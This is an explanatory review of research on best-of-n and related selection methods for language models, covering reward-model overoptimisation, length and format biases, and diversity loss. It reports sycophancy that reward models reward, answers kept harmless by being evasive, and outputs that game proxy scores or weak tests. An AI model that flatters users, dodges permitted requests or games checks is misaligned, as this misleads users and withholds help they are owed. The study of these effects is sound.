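Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n with an ideal n can be optimal if the reference model covers good answers very well. Under more realistic conditions it is not optimal, and it overoptimises when n is large. Their alternative, *InferenceTimePessimism*, adds a penalty that grows with C and limits how far probability can concentrate on a few answers. It draws candidates and accepts or rejects them at random, with high-scoring candidates more likely to be accepted. They prove that this method is optimal by their measure and that its guarantee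 doesn't worsen as n grows.

Sriraman and Block reach a more favorable conclusion about best-of-n by measuring its win rate, the chance that the selected answer is truly better than a fresh draw. They argue that win rate suits reward models, which people mostly train and evaluate by comparing pairs of answers. If people only observe which of two answers a person prefers, it's unclear whether a true numerical quality exists. Squared error also depends on the units of the score. Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the scores' variance by 100 and can greatly change the squared error, but best-of-n would still pick the same answers.

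Selection can achieve a high win rate while lowering average quality, because a win rate counts every loss equally. Suppose selection returns an answer worth 1 point in 95% of cases and one worth −100 points in the other 5%, while a fresh draw is always worth 0. The win rate is 95%, but the average quality is −4.05. Win rate also counts every win equally, so it undervalues rare, exceptionally good answers. A scorer that rarely ranks pairs wrongly guarantees a good win rate at moderate n, but Sriraman and Block show that it provides no comparable guarantee for average quality.

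When every answer is either right or wrong, the two measures agree up to a constant factor. Huang and colleagues had already found tuned best-of-n optimal in that case, so the dispute doesn't affect maths problems with a single correct answer. It matters most for open-ended answers. Win rate seems reasonable for a writing assistant, where one bad draft does little harm, but dangerous for medical advice.

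To prevent overoptimisation at large n, Sriraman and Block propose a different regularised best-of-n. It penalises only the part of an answer's probability that selection raises above M times its original level, for some chosen M. They prove that its win rate doesn't decay as n grows, and that Huang and colleagues' penalty can do arbitrarily worse by this measure. They also note that in the earlier experiments, well-tuned best-of-n mostly beat the more complicated method, either giving better answers or needing fewer draws.

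### Programs that pass weak tests

Wrong programs can also pass weak tests. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan argued in *Inference Scaling fLaws* (2024) that these false positives cap what repeated sampling can achieve.

Suppose 30% of a model's programs for a problem are correct and always pass the filter, and 10% of the wrong ones pass too. Then 37% of the programs pass, and 81% of those are correct. Drawing more programs makes it more likely that at least one passes, but the share of passing programs that are correct stays at 81%, which caps accuracy. If only 5% of the programs are correct, the cap is 34%, and if the model can't solve the problem at all, every program that passes is wrong.

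Extra draws therefore do the most harm on hard problems, where the developer would often have had no program instead of a wrong one. Suppose half of a developer's problems are easy, with 50% of programs correct and a tenth of the wrong ones passing. The other half are hard, with 1% correct and a twentieth of the wrong ones passing. A correct program scores 1 point, a wrong one that passes scores -1, and reporting failure scores 0. The average score per problem is 0.21 with one draw, peaks at 0.32 with four, and drops to 0.20 with 16 and 0.08 with 64. Nearly all the easy problems have a passing program after four draws, so later draws mainly replace reported failures on hard problems with wrong programs.

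Better tests raise the cap, and a selection rule that uses only pass or fail results cannot replace them. A developer can also limit the number of draws and have the system report failure when it reaches that limit.

### Marking down unfamiliar answers

If reward models go wrong mostly on unusual answers, a selection rule can trust their ratings less on those answers. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, do this with a *pessimistic* score:

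pessimistic score = reward model's score − λ × unfamiliarity

To measure unfamiliarity, the method trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on ordinary answers from the language model. The network predicts well on answers like those it trained on and badly on others, so a larger prediction error indicates a more unusual answer. Training it requires prompts and sampled answers but no human labels.

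The tests used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, with a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. GSM8K is a set of school maths word problems, MATH-500 contains harder competition problems, and BIG-Bench Hard covers varied reasoning tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512.

| Benchmark | Reward model only | Reward model with penalty | Familiarity only |
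|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The penalty removed most of the fall on GSM8K and about half of it on BIG-Bench Hard, although the network had trained only on GSM8K. More surprisingly, the last column shows that on the two other benchmarks, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar answer worked better than combining the two. Much of the benefit on those benchmarks came from avoiding odd answers, and the reward model's ratings were apparently making the choice worse. The penalty might help less with a stronger reward model.

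On GSM8K with n = 512, penalizing unfamiliarity with a weight of 0.2 raised accuracy by only about one point over the reward model alone, while a weight of 0.8 raised it by almost ten. Computing the penalty takes two more network passes per candidate, which Yu and colleagues estimate is about the same order of computation as scoring the candidate. They also argue that InferenceTimePessimism is too conservative in practice, because it limits all unusual answers alike, including good ones that the reward model rates correctly.

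### Choosing n from logged answers

A developer can also keep plain best-of-n and look for a safe value of n. In *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) show how much the right value varies between models. They ran best-of-n on GSM8K with three small language models, using an OpenAssistant reward model as the scorer. Compared with a single draw, best-of-256 gained 4.2 percentage points for Gemma-2-2B but lost 0.5 for Llama-3.2-3B and 1.5 for Qwen3.5-4B. The proxy score kept rising in all three cases, so a developer could not have detected the losses from it.

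With a better reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, selection helped every language model. At the values of n the method chose, Gemma gained 22.9 points, Llama 15.1 and Qwen 2.9. Qwen had also lost the most with the weaker reward model, so a developer who upgrades the language model should check n again.

Their method needs one logged answer per prompt with a known outcome, such as whether it was correct. It draws more answers to the same prompt and uses their scores to find where the logged answer ranks. These extra answers don't need known outcomes. The rank shows how much more or less likely best-of-n would have been to return the logged answer, and the method weights the outcome accordingly. It combines the weighted outcomes with a separate prediction of quality, so that the logged data can correct the prediction's errors. HedgeTune, by comparison, needs a true score for every sampled answer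 it uses.

The simplest rule then picks the n with the highest estimated accuracy. For Qwen with the weak scorer, the best choice was n = 1, meaning no selection, but noise in the estimates often made a larger n look better. This rule chose a harmful n in 73% of repeated trials and lost 0.82 points on average. A more cautious rule accounts for the uncertainty in each estimate and raises n above 1 only when the estimates show an improvement with high confidence. It chose a harmful n in 14% of trials and lost 0.19 points on average.

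Caution reduces the gains when selection works well. With the better scorer, the cautious rule gained 14.1 points for Llama instead of 15.1, and 2.2 for Qwen instead of 2.9. Schweisthal and colleagues also found that their confidence intervals became too narrow at the largest values of n, which probably explains some of the remaining harmful choices. Best-of-256 favors answers so rare in the logs that 3,973 logged prompts carried about as much information as 25 equally weighted ones.

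## What is lost when answers are selected for one quality?

Selecting answers by a proxy score also changes qualities that the score doesn't target. Answers differ in length, tone, caution and other ways, and any feature that tends to come with a high score becomes more common in the answers people receive.

In one idealised case the size of the change is easy to calculate. Take two qualities of the reference model's answers, X and Y, and measure each in standard deviations from its average. If they are jointly normal (every weighted sum of them follows a normal distribution) with correlation ρ, then Y splits into a part that follows X and a part unrelated to it:

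Y = ρ × X + √(1 − ρ²) × Z

Here Z is a standard normal variable independent of X. Best-of-n on X raises the average of X to m(n), the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, and leaves the average of Z at zero. So

average change in Y = ρ × m(n)

For n = 16, m(n) is 1.77, so with ρ = −0.3, picking the best of 16 answers by X lowers Y by 0.53 standard deviations on average. The loss grows slowly with n, to 0.70 at n = 64 and 0.97 at n = 1,024. Bad answers increase more than the average loss suggests. Answers as poor on Y as the reference model's worst 5% make up about 12% of what best-of-16 returns.

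In practice, selection uses a proxy score. Suppose quality ratings have a standard deviation of one point and length is unrelated to quality, but the scorer adds half a point to the rating for every standard deviation of extra length. The score then has a correlation of 0.45 with length, and choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers increases length by 0.79 standard deviations on average.

### Where the rule breaks down

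Predicting how selection for one quality will affect another requires the correlation between them among answers to the same prompt, because those are the answers best-of-n compares. Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, report correlations both across prompts and within them for two measures of word overlap, ROUGE-L and BLEU, on nine datasets of personal writing. On one dataset, prompts with a high average ROUGE-L also tended to have a high average BLEU, with a correlation of 0.69. Among the 64 candidate answers to a single prompt, the correlation was 0.38. Selecting the best of 64 by ROUGE-L should therefore raise BLEU by about 0.9 standard deviations, not the 1.6 that the correlation across prompts would suggest. The correlation across prompts was higher on eight of the nine datasets. Easier prompts produce higher scores on both measures, but this doesn't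 help to choose between answers to the same prompt.

The correlation between an answer's length and its rating can also differ between short and long answers, so a single figure may not describe both. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained a small network to predict a reward model's rating from an answer's length alone. The predicted rating rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off and in some cases fell slightly. For length alone, such a reward model would rate a 90-token answer much higher than a 30-token one, but would rate 200-token and 400-token answers about the same.

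The worst case is a correlation that reverses among the highest scores, as with the earlier scorer that ranked only the bottom 95% of answers correctly. In that example, the correlation between an answer's percentile and its quality was 0.73, yet best-of-16 did worse than a single draw. A correlation measured on ordinary answers is therefore a reasonable guide when n is small but a poor one when n is large.

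### Length, format and confidence

Longer answers are the best-known side effect of selecting with a reward model, but not all current reward models favor length. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them on school maths questions. Each question had a wrong answer and two correct ones, a short one averaging about 170 words and a long one averaging about 480. A reward model with no length bias should prefer the short and long correct answers to the wrong one equally often. An older OpenAssistant model did much better when the correct answer was long. Several newer models did worse when it was long, sometimes preferring a concise wrong answer. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

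Fein and colleagues also measured the bias in a best-of-64 setting, on prompts from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions. Within a prompt, the correlation between rating and length averaged 0.10 in absolute size. By the rule above, best-of-64 would then change length by a modest 0.23 standard deviations or so. The team reduced the correlation to 0.04 by editing the reward models' activations. They took the average difference between activations on long and short correct answers as a "length direction", and removed that component before the model computed its rating. The selected answers' length-adjusted win rate rose for four of the five reward models. On maths questions, the same kind of correction raised average best-of-64 accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%.

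Zhao and colleagues found a larger effect when they corrected the reward model during training. They penalised any correlation between its ratings and the ratings that length alone predicted, then ran best-of-8 with two language models. The correction shortened the selected answers from 148 to 125 tokens for Qwen2.5-7B and from 179 to 123 for Gemma2-9B. With GPT-4 as judge, win rates against the unselected model rose from 73.8% to 76.4% for Qwen and from 65.8% to 67.8% for Gemma, so the extra length had not made the answers better by that measure. The experiment compares reward models with each other, so it doesn't show how much selection itself lengthens answers.

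Removing a reward model's preference for length can make it less accurate when people prefer the longer answer, as they did in 58% of the test pairs. On those pairs, the Qwen-based reward model's accuracy fell from 80.7% to 73.6% after the correction, while on pairs where people preferred the shorter answer it rose from 56.9% to 65.7%.

Format can influence the choice too. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, noticed that in the maths section of a popular test for reward models, every correct solution had its result in a box and every wrong one had it under an "Answer" heading. When they swapped the two formats, a reward model's accuracy dropped from over 95% to 73%. A developer who selects with such a model may be choosing partly by layout. The team then trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar ratings. Rewording and reformatting lowered its accuracy on difficult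 chat questions by 8.7 points, compared with 16.6 for a standard model, though it was 4.2 points less accurate on the unaltered questions.

Selecting answers with a reward model tends to remove expressions of doubt. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers, the accuracy of five reward models fell by an average of 22.6%. All five also gave wrong answers higher scores without the caveat, even though it would have warned the reader. These tests used constructed pairs of answers, and how much confidence best-of-n adds in practice depends on how often the reference model hedges in only some of its answers.

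The scores given to maths solutions may depend little on whether they address the question. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, used a scorer to pick the best of 16 solutions to each problem, which raised average accuracy on four maths benchmarks from 64.4% to 66.5%. With the question deleted from the scorer's input, accuracy still reached 66.1%. The scores mostly reflected whether each solution made sense by itself, so a coherent solution to a misread problem might also score highly. The question still had some effect when it was included, since pairing solutions with the wrong questions disturbed the ranking more than removing the questions did.

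### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. People sometimes prefer sycophantic answers, and reward models learn this preference from them. Fein and colleagues took questions for which a reward model rated the correct option highest, then had the user suggest a wrong option. The reward models favored agreeing with the user in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing an "agreement direction" from their activations didn't solve the problem, because it also weakened their preference for agreeing with users who were right, or caused other trade-offs.

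Selecting answers with such a model doesn't necessarily make them more sycophantic. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested this on models that are now several generations old. They drew 32 answers per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful, and selected among them with the reward model used to train Claude 2. Selection made answers less likely to give in to a user's wrong suggestion in one test, and less likely to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem in another. Selecting with the same reward model reduced sycophancy further when the researchers put a request for truthfulness, and an assistant's agreement to it, before each conversation it rated.

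In a second experiment, the researchers prompted the language model to agree convincingly with users' misconceptions and drew 4,096 answers for each one. On the hardest misconceptions, a scorer that always ranked truthful answers first still selected a sycophantic answer about 25% of the time, presumably because the pool contained no truthful one. The Claude 2 reward model selected a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. So in roughly half of all selections on these misconceptions, a truthful answer was available but the reward model scored a sycophantic one higher.

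Both findings fit the rule for correlated qualities. The reward model's ratings were correlated with truthfulness, so selecting by them helped on average, but the correlation was too weak for selection to find a rare truthful answer among thousands of persuasive wrong ones. Whether sycophancy counts as a loss from selection depends on the comparison, because readers got better answers than they would have without selection, but much worse ones than the best in the same pool.

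### Harmless because evasive

A scorer that penalizes harmful answers can favor answers that avoid the question. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) had 324 crowdworkers try to provoke harmful replies from several kinds of chatbot. One kind generated 16 replies, ranked them with a reward model trained on earlier attacks, and showed the two ranked least harmful. It was the hardest to provoke at all three model sizes, harder even than a chatbot trained by reinforcement learning against the same reward model. But the researchers observed that it tended to stay harmless by being evasive.

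Ganguli and colleagues had foreseen that a model can be harmless simply by refusing to help, so they trained the reward model on judgments of helpfulness as well. The selected replies were still evasive. The researchers didn't measure how evasive the replies were, and their crowdworkers were trying to cause harm, so the experiment doesn't show how evasive the chatbot would have been with ordinary requests.

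### Translations that please the metric

Translation researchers have measured these side effects in unusual detail because they have many automatic metrics and an established way for people to count errors. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) drew 128 translations per sentence from Gemini 1.0 Pro, an early Google model. Their main selection method, *minimum Bayes risk decoding*, uses a metric to compare each candidate with the others, which serve as reference translations, and returns the candidate with the best average score. They ran it with a dozen metrics on 14 language pairs and scored the chosen translations with all the metrics. The table compares three of the choices with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token.

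| Chosen by | MetricX (lower is better) | XCOMET-XXL | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.58 | 82.3 | 57.2 | 26.4 |
| MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 50.3 | 18.1 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 50.4 | 18.5 |
| chrF | 1.54 | 82.6 | 58.6 | 25.8 |

MetricX and XCOMET-XXL are neural networks trained to rate translations. Selecting translations by either metric improved scores on both, with a much larger gain on the metric used for selection. BLEU and chrF, which measure word and character overlap with a human translation, fell sharply. Random sampling, rather than selection, may explain some of that drop, because greedy decoding tends to produce more predictable wording than sampling does.

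The metrics alone can't show whether the translations improved. A translation can overlap less with the one human translation and still be good, and XCOMET-XXL may have given higher scores to translations selected by MetricX because the two networks make the same errors. So Kovacs and colleagues had raters mark errors in 400 passages for each of six language pairs. The raters found translations chosen by a single metric no better than greedy ones. The researchers suggest that the neural metrics gave high scores to fluent but inaccurate translations. If so, selection made the translations more fluent but less accurate. Earlier human evaluations had found selected translations better than greedy ones, so the result may depend on the model and the metric.

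Selecting with one metric and evaluating with another is the usual precaution, but it failed here because related metrics shared the bias. A developer who selects with one reward model and checks the results with another trained on similar data runs the same risk.

### Writing like a particular person

General reward models learn what most people prefer, which may not help someone who wants text in their own style. Ma and colleagues used nine datasets covering headlines, paper titles, tweets, answers to personal questions, and explanations of why a user might like a product or place. Each prompt includes material about the user. They measured success by ROUGE-L overlap with the text the user wrote.

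The language model, Qwen2.5-7B, often produced a close match to the user's own text among its 64 candidates, but four general reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters mostly failed to pick it. Even the best of them captured at most 23% of the possible improvement, and less than 12% on eight of the nine datasets. On long answers to personal questions, no reward model did better than a single draw, however many candidates it chose from. As the number of candidates grew, the match to the user's text stayed flat or declined, except on the product and place explanations, where it slowly improved. By the rule for correlated qualities, the correlation between the general ratings and personal style was about zero, and sometimes negative.

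A much smaller scorer, a network of about 3 million parameters, beat all four reward models on every dataset, and its choices kept improving up to n = 64. The team trained it to predict each candidate's overlap with the user's text from the language model's internal activations. Its choices also had the highest BLEU scores, although it was trained only on ROUGE-L. That is some evidence that it learned more than patterns specific to one metric, but both metrics count shared wording, and an answer can suit a person without using the words they would have chosen. The paper includes no test in which users judge the results.

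### Deleting doubtful claims

A selection step can also choose among the parts of one answer. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) proposes a filter that removes doubtful claims until what remains is probably all correct. A language model splits an answer into separate claims, a second step gives each claim a confidence score, and the filter deletes every claim that scores below a threshold.

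To set the threshold, the developer needs some example prompts with answers that people have checked. Say one answer makes five claims:

| Confidence | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct? | yes | yes | no | yes | no |

The lowest threshold that leaves only correct claims is just above 0.70. It deletes both false claims and the true one at 0.60. The developer finds this lowest safe threshold for each example and sorts the results from smallest to largest. For a target of 90%, the developer then takes the value in position (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up, where n is now the number of examples. With 99 examples, that is the 90th smallest value.

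The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If a new prompt comes from the same source as the examples, its lowest safe threshold is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. There is therefore at least a 90% chance that it is no higher than the chosen threshold, in which case everything left in the answer is correct. The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are inaccurate, though the filter then has to delete more.

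In tests on GPT-4, Mohri and Hashimoto's filter raised the share of entirely correct answers from 30% to 80% on biographies, from 78% to 93% on short factual questions, and from 75% to 95% on competition maths. They report that the filter kept most of the original claims.

The guarantee doesn't limit how much content the filter removes. A filter that deleted everything would satisfy it, because an empty answer contains no false claims and so counts as correct. Because one threshold has to work for nearly all prompts, it is stricter than most of them need. In the example with 99 prompts, 89 could have used a lower one. The 90% target is an average, so a filter that leaves only correct claims in 98% of answers about famous people and 82% of answers about obscure ones meets it if the two groups are equally common.

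Deleting claims one at a time can also damage the remaining text. If a biography states that a woman founded a company in 1998 and that it went public three years later, removing the first claim leaves the reader unable to tell which company went public or when. Removing a step from a mathematical proof can leave later steps unsupported. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore extends the method to keep claims that are coherent as a set as well as factual.

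*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) describes a method that samples complete answers instead of deleting claims from them. It draws from the reference model's distribution, restricted to answers whose claims score high enough in total, and calibrates the threshold to reach the desired level of factuality. This is a form of exact conditioning, so each answer is one that the model could have written whole. In the paper's tests, these answers were significantly more useful for later tasks than edited ones, especially when claims depended heavily on each other. Deletion can always return an answer, even if it's empty, but this method is harder to apply to prompts for which the model rarely or never writes an answer that passes. Calibration requires an estimate of how often answers pass, which is unreliable when almost none do.

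### Selecting on several criteria

Selection improves several qualities at once whenever the score correlates positively with all of them. Choosing translations by chrF improved both neural metrics a little, although BLEU fell. Selecting answers with the Claude 2 reward model raised that model's ratings of them and made them less sycophantic on two tests. When a quality correlates negatively with the score, a developer who can measure that quality can include it in the selection rule. The table compares four rules for n = 16 and ρ = −0.3, assuming both qualities are measured perfectly. The last row is approximate.

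| Rule | Change in X | Change in Y |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the highest X | +1.77 | −0.53 |
| Pick the highest X + 0.3 × Y | +1.68 | 0 |
| Pick the highest X + Y | +1.04 | +1.04 |
| Drop candidates below the median on Y, then pick the highest X | +1.12 | +0.65 |

The second rule, which gives Y a small weight, eliminates the loss in Y and reduces the gain in X by only 5%. This works because the top few of 16 candidates are often close on X, so the rule can select one that is better on Y and only slightly worse on X.

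For the same gain in X, a suitable weighted sum would raise Y by an average of 0.97, compared with 0.65 for the rule with a floor. But a weighted sum sometimes selects an answer with a terrible Y because its X is excellent, which a floor prevents. That matters for qualities such as safety, where one very bad answer can outweigh many slightly better ones. A rule with a floor must also specify what to do when every candidate fails. Here that would happen on only about one in 65,000 prompts, but it would happen much more often with a stricter floor.

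Metrics on different scales are hard to add up, so Kovacs and colleagues combined ranks. They ranked the 128 translations by each metric and chose the one with the best average rank. They also tried choosing the translation whose worst rank was best, which works like a minimum standard on every metric, and filtering the pool with some metrics before choosing with others. Translations chosen by many of the combined rules scored well even on metrics the rules hadn't used. Combining metrics without any word-overlap metrics still gave better overlap scores than selecting with any single neural metric.

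In the human evaluation, the best system overall chose translations by averaging their ranks across metrics whose licences permit commercial use, including both neural and word-overlap metrics. Raters found significantly fewer or less serious errors in its translations than in those from greedy decoding. Selecting from the same candidates with a single metric had produced no improvement.

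## Do selected answers become more alike?

A selection rule can improve every quality it measures and still make the answers readers see less varied. Whether it reduces variety depends partly on which answers one compares.

*Pool diversity* is how much the candidates for one prompt differ before the system picks among them. *Output diversity* is how much the answers people receive differ, either when the same prompt is sent many times or from one prompt to another. Suppose a thousand parents ask a chatbot for a bedtime story and all get one about a lost dragon. Output diversity for that prompt is low. Pool diversity could still be high if the candidates included many stories about pirates and talking trains, and diversity across prompts could be high because the chatbot's answers to tax questions look nothing like its stories.

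Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, turned the two kinds of output diversity into formulas. Let D be any function that rates how varied a set of answers is. With 500 prompts and 16 answers to each,

per-prompt diversity = average over prompts of D(the 16 answers to that prompt)

cross-prompt diversity = D(one answer to each of the 500 prompts)

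### Counting words and comparing meanings

The simplest choice of D is the *type-token ratio*, the number of different words in a set of answers divided by the total number of words. It falls as texts get longer because common words repeat, so a selection rule that favors long answers can lower it without making the answers more alike. Kirk and colleagues used a lexical measure that corrects for length, *expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams* (EAD), which divides the number of different runs of one to five words by the number that random drawing would produce in a text of the same size.

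Their semantic measure uses Sentence-BERT, a neural network that turns each text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get embeddings that point in similar directions. The measure is one minus the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of each pair of answers, so it is zero when they all point the same way.

Lexical measures of diversity count rewording as variety, so they can rise even when answers become more alike in meaning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared stories from a model before and after its later training. EAD, a lexical measure, rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

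Embeddings can miss differences that matter to a reader. "The mushroom is edible" and "The mushroom is not edible" share a topic and most of their words, so their embeddings may be close. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) instead counts answers that differ in ways relevant to the task. For creative writing, a sampling method designed to increase variety raised this count from about 2 to about 4.5 across answers pooled from several models, but embedding distance grew only slightly.

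### Two kinds of answer

Suppose 60% of the reference model's answers to a prompt are of kind A and 40% are of kind B, and every A scores slightly higher than every B. Best-of-n returns a B only if all n draws are Bs, which for n = 4 happens 0.4⁴ ≈ 2.6% of the time. This rate doesn't depend on how much higher the As score, because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores.

Of the pools of four, 84% still contain both kinds of answer. But with selection, the chance that two people who send the same prompt get different kinds falls from 48% to 5%.

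In practice, the scores of As and Bs usually overlap, either because the scorer is noisy or because some Bs are better than some As. The next table shows how often the system returns a B. In the rows with overlap, scores within each kind follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and A has the higher average. The last two rows use soft best-of-n, which picks a candidate at random but favors higher scores. In those rows, every A scores exactly 0.1 more than every B.

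| Scores and rule | B's share, n = 4 | B's share, n = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Every A scores higher, best-of-n | 2.6% | 0.00004% |
| Overlap, A ahead by 1 on average, best-of-n | 19% | 9% |
| Overlap, A ahead by 0.1 on average, best-of-n | 38% | 36% |
| Soft best-of-n, λ = 0.1 | 24% | 21% |
| Soft best-of-n, λ = 1 | 38% | 38% |

Overlap slows the fall in B's share, but with normally distributed scores the share still approaches zero as n grows. Soft selection keeps the share above a minimum because its output approaches the tilted distribution described in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*. For λ = 0.1, B's share never drops below about 20%, however many candidates the system draws. However, soft selection also returns more of the answers that score low because they are bad.

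Selection can also make answers more varied. If B makes up only 10% of the model's output but always scores higher, the chance that two people get different kinds of answer rises from 18% to 45% with best-of-4. It falls to 30% with best-of-16 and to 0.2% with best-of-64, because nearly everyone then gets a B.

### What experiments have measured

Kirk and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts, starting from Meta's early LLaMA 7B model. They compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, with reinforcement learning from human feedback and with best-of-16 from the supervised model. Best-of-16 summaries were about as varied across prompts as the supervised model's, or more varied, by both EAD and the semantic measure. The reinforcement-trained model's summaries were slightly less varied. GPT-4 rated the best-of-16 summaries highest. Since best-of-16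 used the same kind of reward model, the reward model alone can't explain why reinforcement learning reduced variety across prompts.

The larger loss of variety was among answers to the same prompt, where the reinforcement-trained model's answers were much less varied than the supervised model's. The main comparison of same-prompt answers left out best-of-n, which would have required 256 draws per prompt to get 16 selected answers.

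Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025), in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, studied best-of-n as a remedy for the side effects of watermarks, which are statistical patterns in a model's choice of words that let software detect machine-written text. They found that watermarking can make models less safe or too cautious, and that picking the best of two to four answers largely corrects this. To check whether this selection made the text more uniform, they computed type-token ratios across a whole set of prompts. Compared with single answers, best-of-2 raised the ratio by about 3% for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and lowered it by 4% to 6% for Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. For each model, the direction was the same with both watermarks they tested.

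Verma and colleagues conclude that there is no systematic loss, and argue that variety across prompts is what users experience. That is true of one person who asks many different questions, but not of many people who ask the same one. If each of 500 prompts has its own A and B, a system that always returns the A can still produce 500 very different answers, so the ratio would hardly change even though every B had gone. Best-of-2 is also a weak test, since it would leave B with 16% of the answers in the two-kinds example, compared with 2.6% for best-of-4.

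The paper concedes that best-of-n reduces variety among the candidates for a single prompt "by definition". This seems wrong, because selection doesn't change how the candidates are drawn, so their variety stays the same. The delivered answers can become more or less varied, depending on which kinds of answer score higher. Neither experiment measures how large this per-prompt effect is for real reward models.

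### When the pool is already narrow

Much of the sameness in deployed models' answers probably comes from training. Karouzos and colleagues traced it through Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy from each stage of training. They drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks. The Think version learned from reasoning examples written by two other models, and the Instruct version from a broader mix of sources. Both were then trained on pairs of better and worse answers (preference training), and after that with reinforcement learning. The table gives the change in semantic diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the original model's diversity.

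| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Versions that skipped the first two stages kept 93% but were much less accurate. The researchers link the early collapse in Think to its narrow training data. The comparison with Instruct is imperfect because Instruct's fine-tuning started from the Think model, which had already collapsed. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) also found that supervised fine-tuning narrows a model's range. It attributes this to training that gives too little weight to rare patterns in the examples and to the loss of some of the model's earlier knowledge.

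Some of this loss of diversity is welcome because it comes from removing wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, while 57% to 64% remained on maths and 83% on a test of following instructions.

Selection can improve quality less when the candidate answers are similar. If quality is normally distributed, choosing the best of 16 answers with even a perfect scorer raises quality by only 1.77 standard deviations on average, and the standard deviation is small when the answers are nearly identical.

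Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal may have run into this limit in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026). They trained a scorer to recognise answers resembling those of a stronger model and used it to pick the best of 16 answers from GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model. A judge model preferred the selected answer to a random other candidate in 58.2% of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie. The figure would have been 100% if there had been no ties and the scorer had agreed perfectly with the judge. The researchers inspected the sets of candidates and found little variety, which they call a plausible reason for the modest gain. Another possible reason is that the scorer had learned to tell two models' answers apart, which is easier than ranking one model's answers to the same prompt.

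The pool of answers can be least varied on the questions where more variety would help most. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning reduced the number of different answers even on questions the model had not yet solved. As the model concentrated on the answers that worked for some questions, it lost variety on the others too. This conflicts somewhat with the small recovery of variety in Think, which had little left to lose when its reinforcement learning began.

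Raising the sampling temperature can widen the pool of answers, but *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) points out that, on a given problem, the temperature that works best for one draw also works best for n. This is because the chance that at least one of n answers is correct rises with the chance that a single one is. A higher temperature can still help when one setting has to serve many problems. Suppose a low temperature solves an easy problem 90% of the time and a hard one 1% of the time, while a high temperature solves them 60% and 10% of the time. The low setting is better for single answers, but with 16 draws and a perfect checker, the high setting solves 91% on average and the low one 57%.

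Pooling answers from several companies' models may add less variety than one would expect. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* found only about two meaningfully different answers per prompt in the pooled outputs of different models under default sampling. Another approach is to request variety in the prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes *verbalized sampling*, in which the model is prompted to write several answers with a probability for each, and one answer is then drawn at random according to those probabilities.

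### Majority voting

Majority voting favors the most common answer. If a model's final answer to a maths problem is A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, B wins the vote 32% of the time with five solutions, 21% with 15, and about 2% with 101. A scorer that always prefers A removes B faster as solutions are added, but voting also removes B almost completely with enough of them.

Voting helps when the most common answer is right, even if most individual attempts are wrong. An answer that appears 30% of the time will usually win if no wrong answer appears more than 5% of the time. But when a misconception is more common than the right answer, extra votes make the result worse. Karouzos and colleagues saw this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular mistakes, where voting among 16 answers lowered the accuracy of every model they tested.

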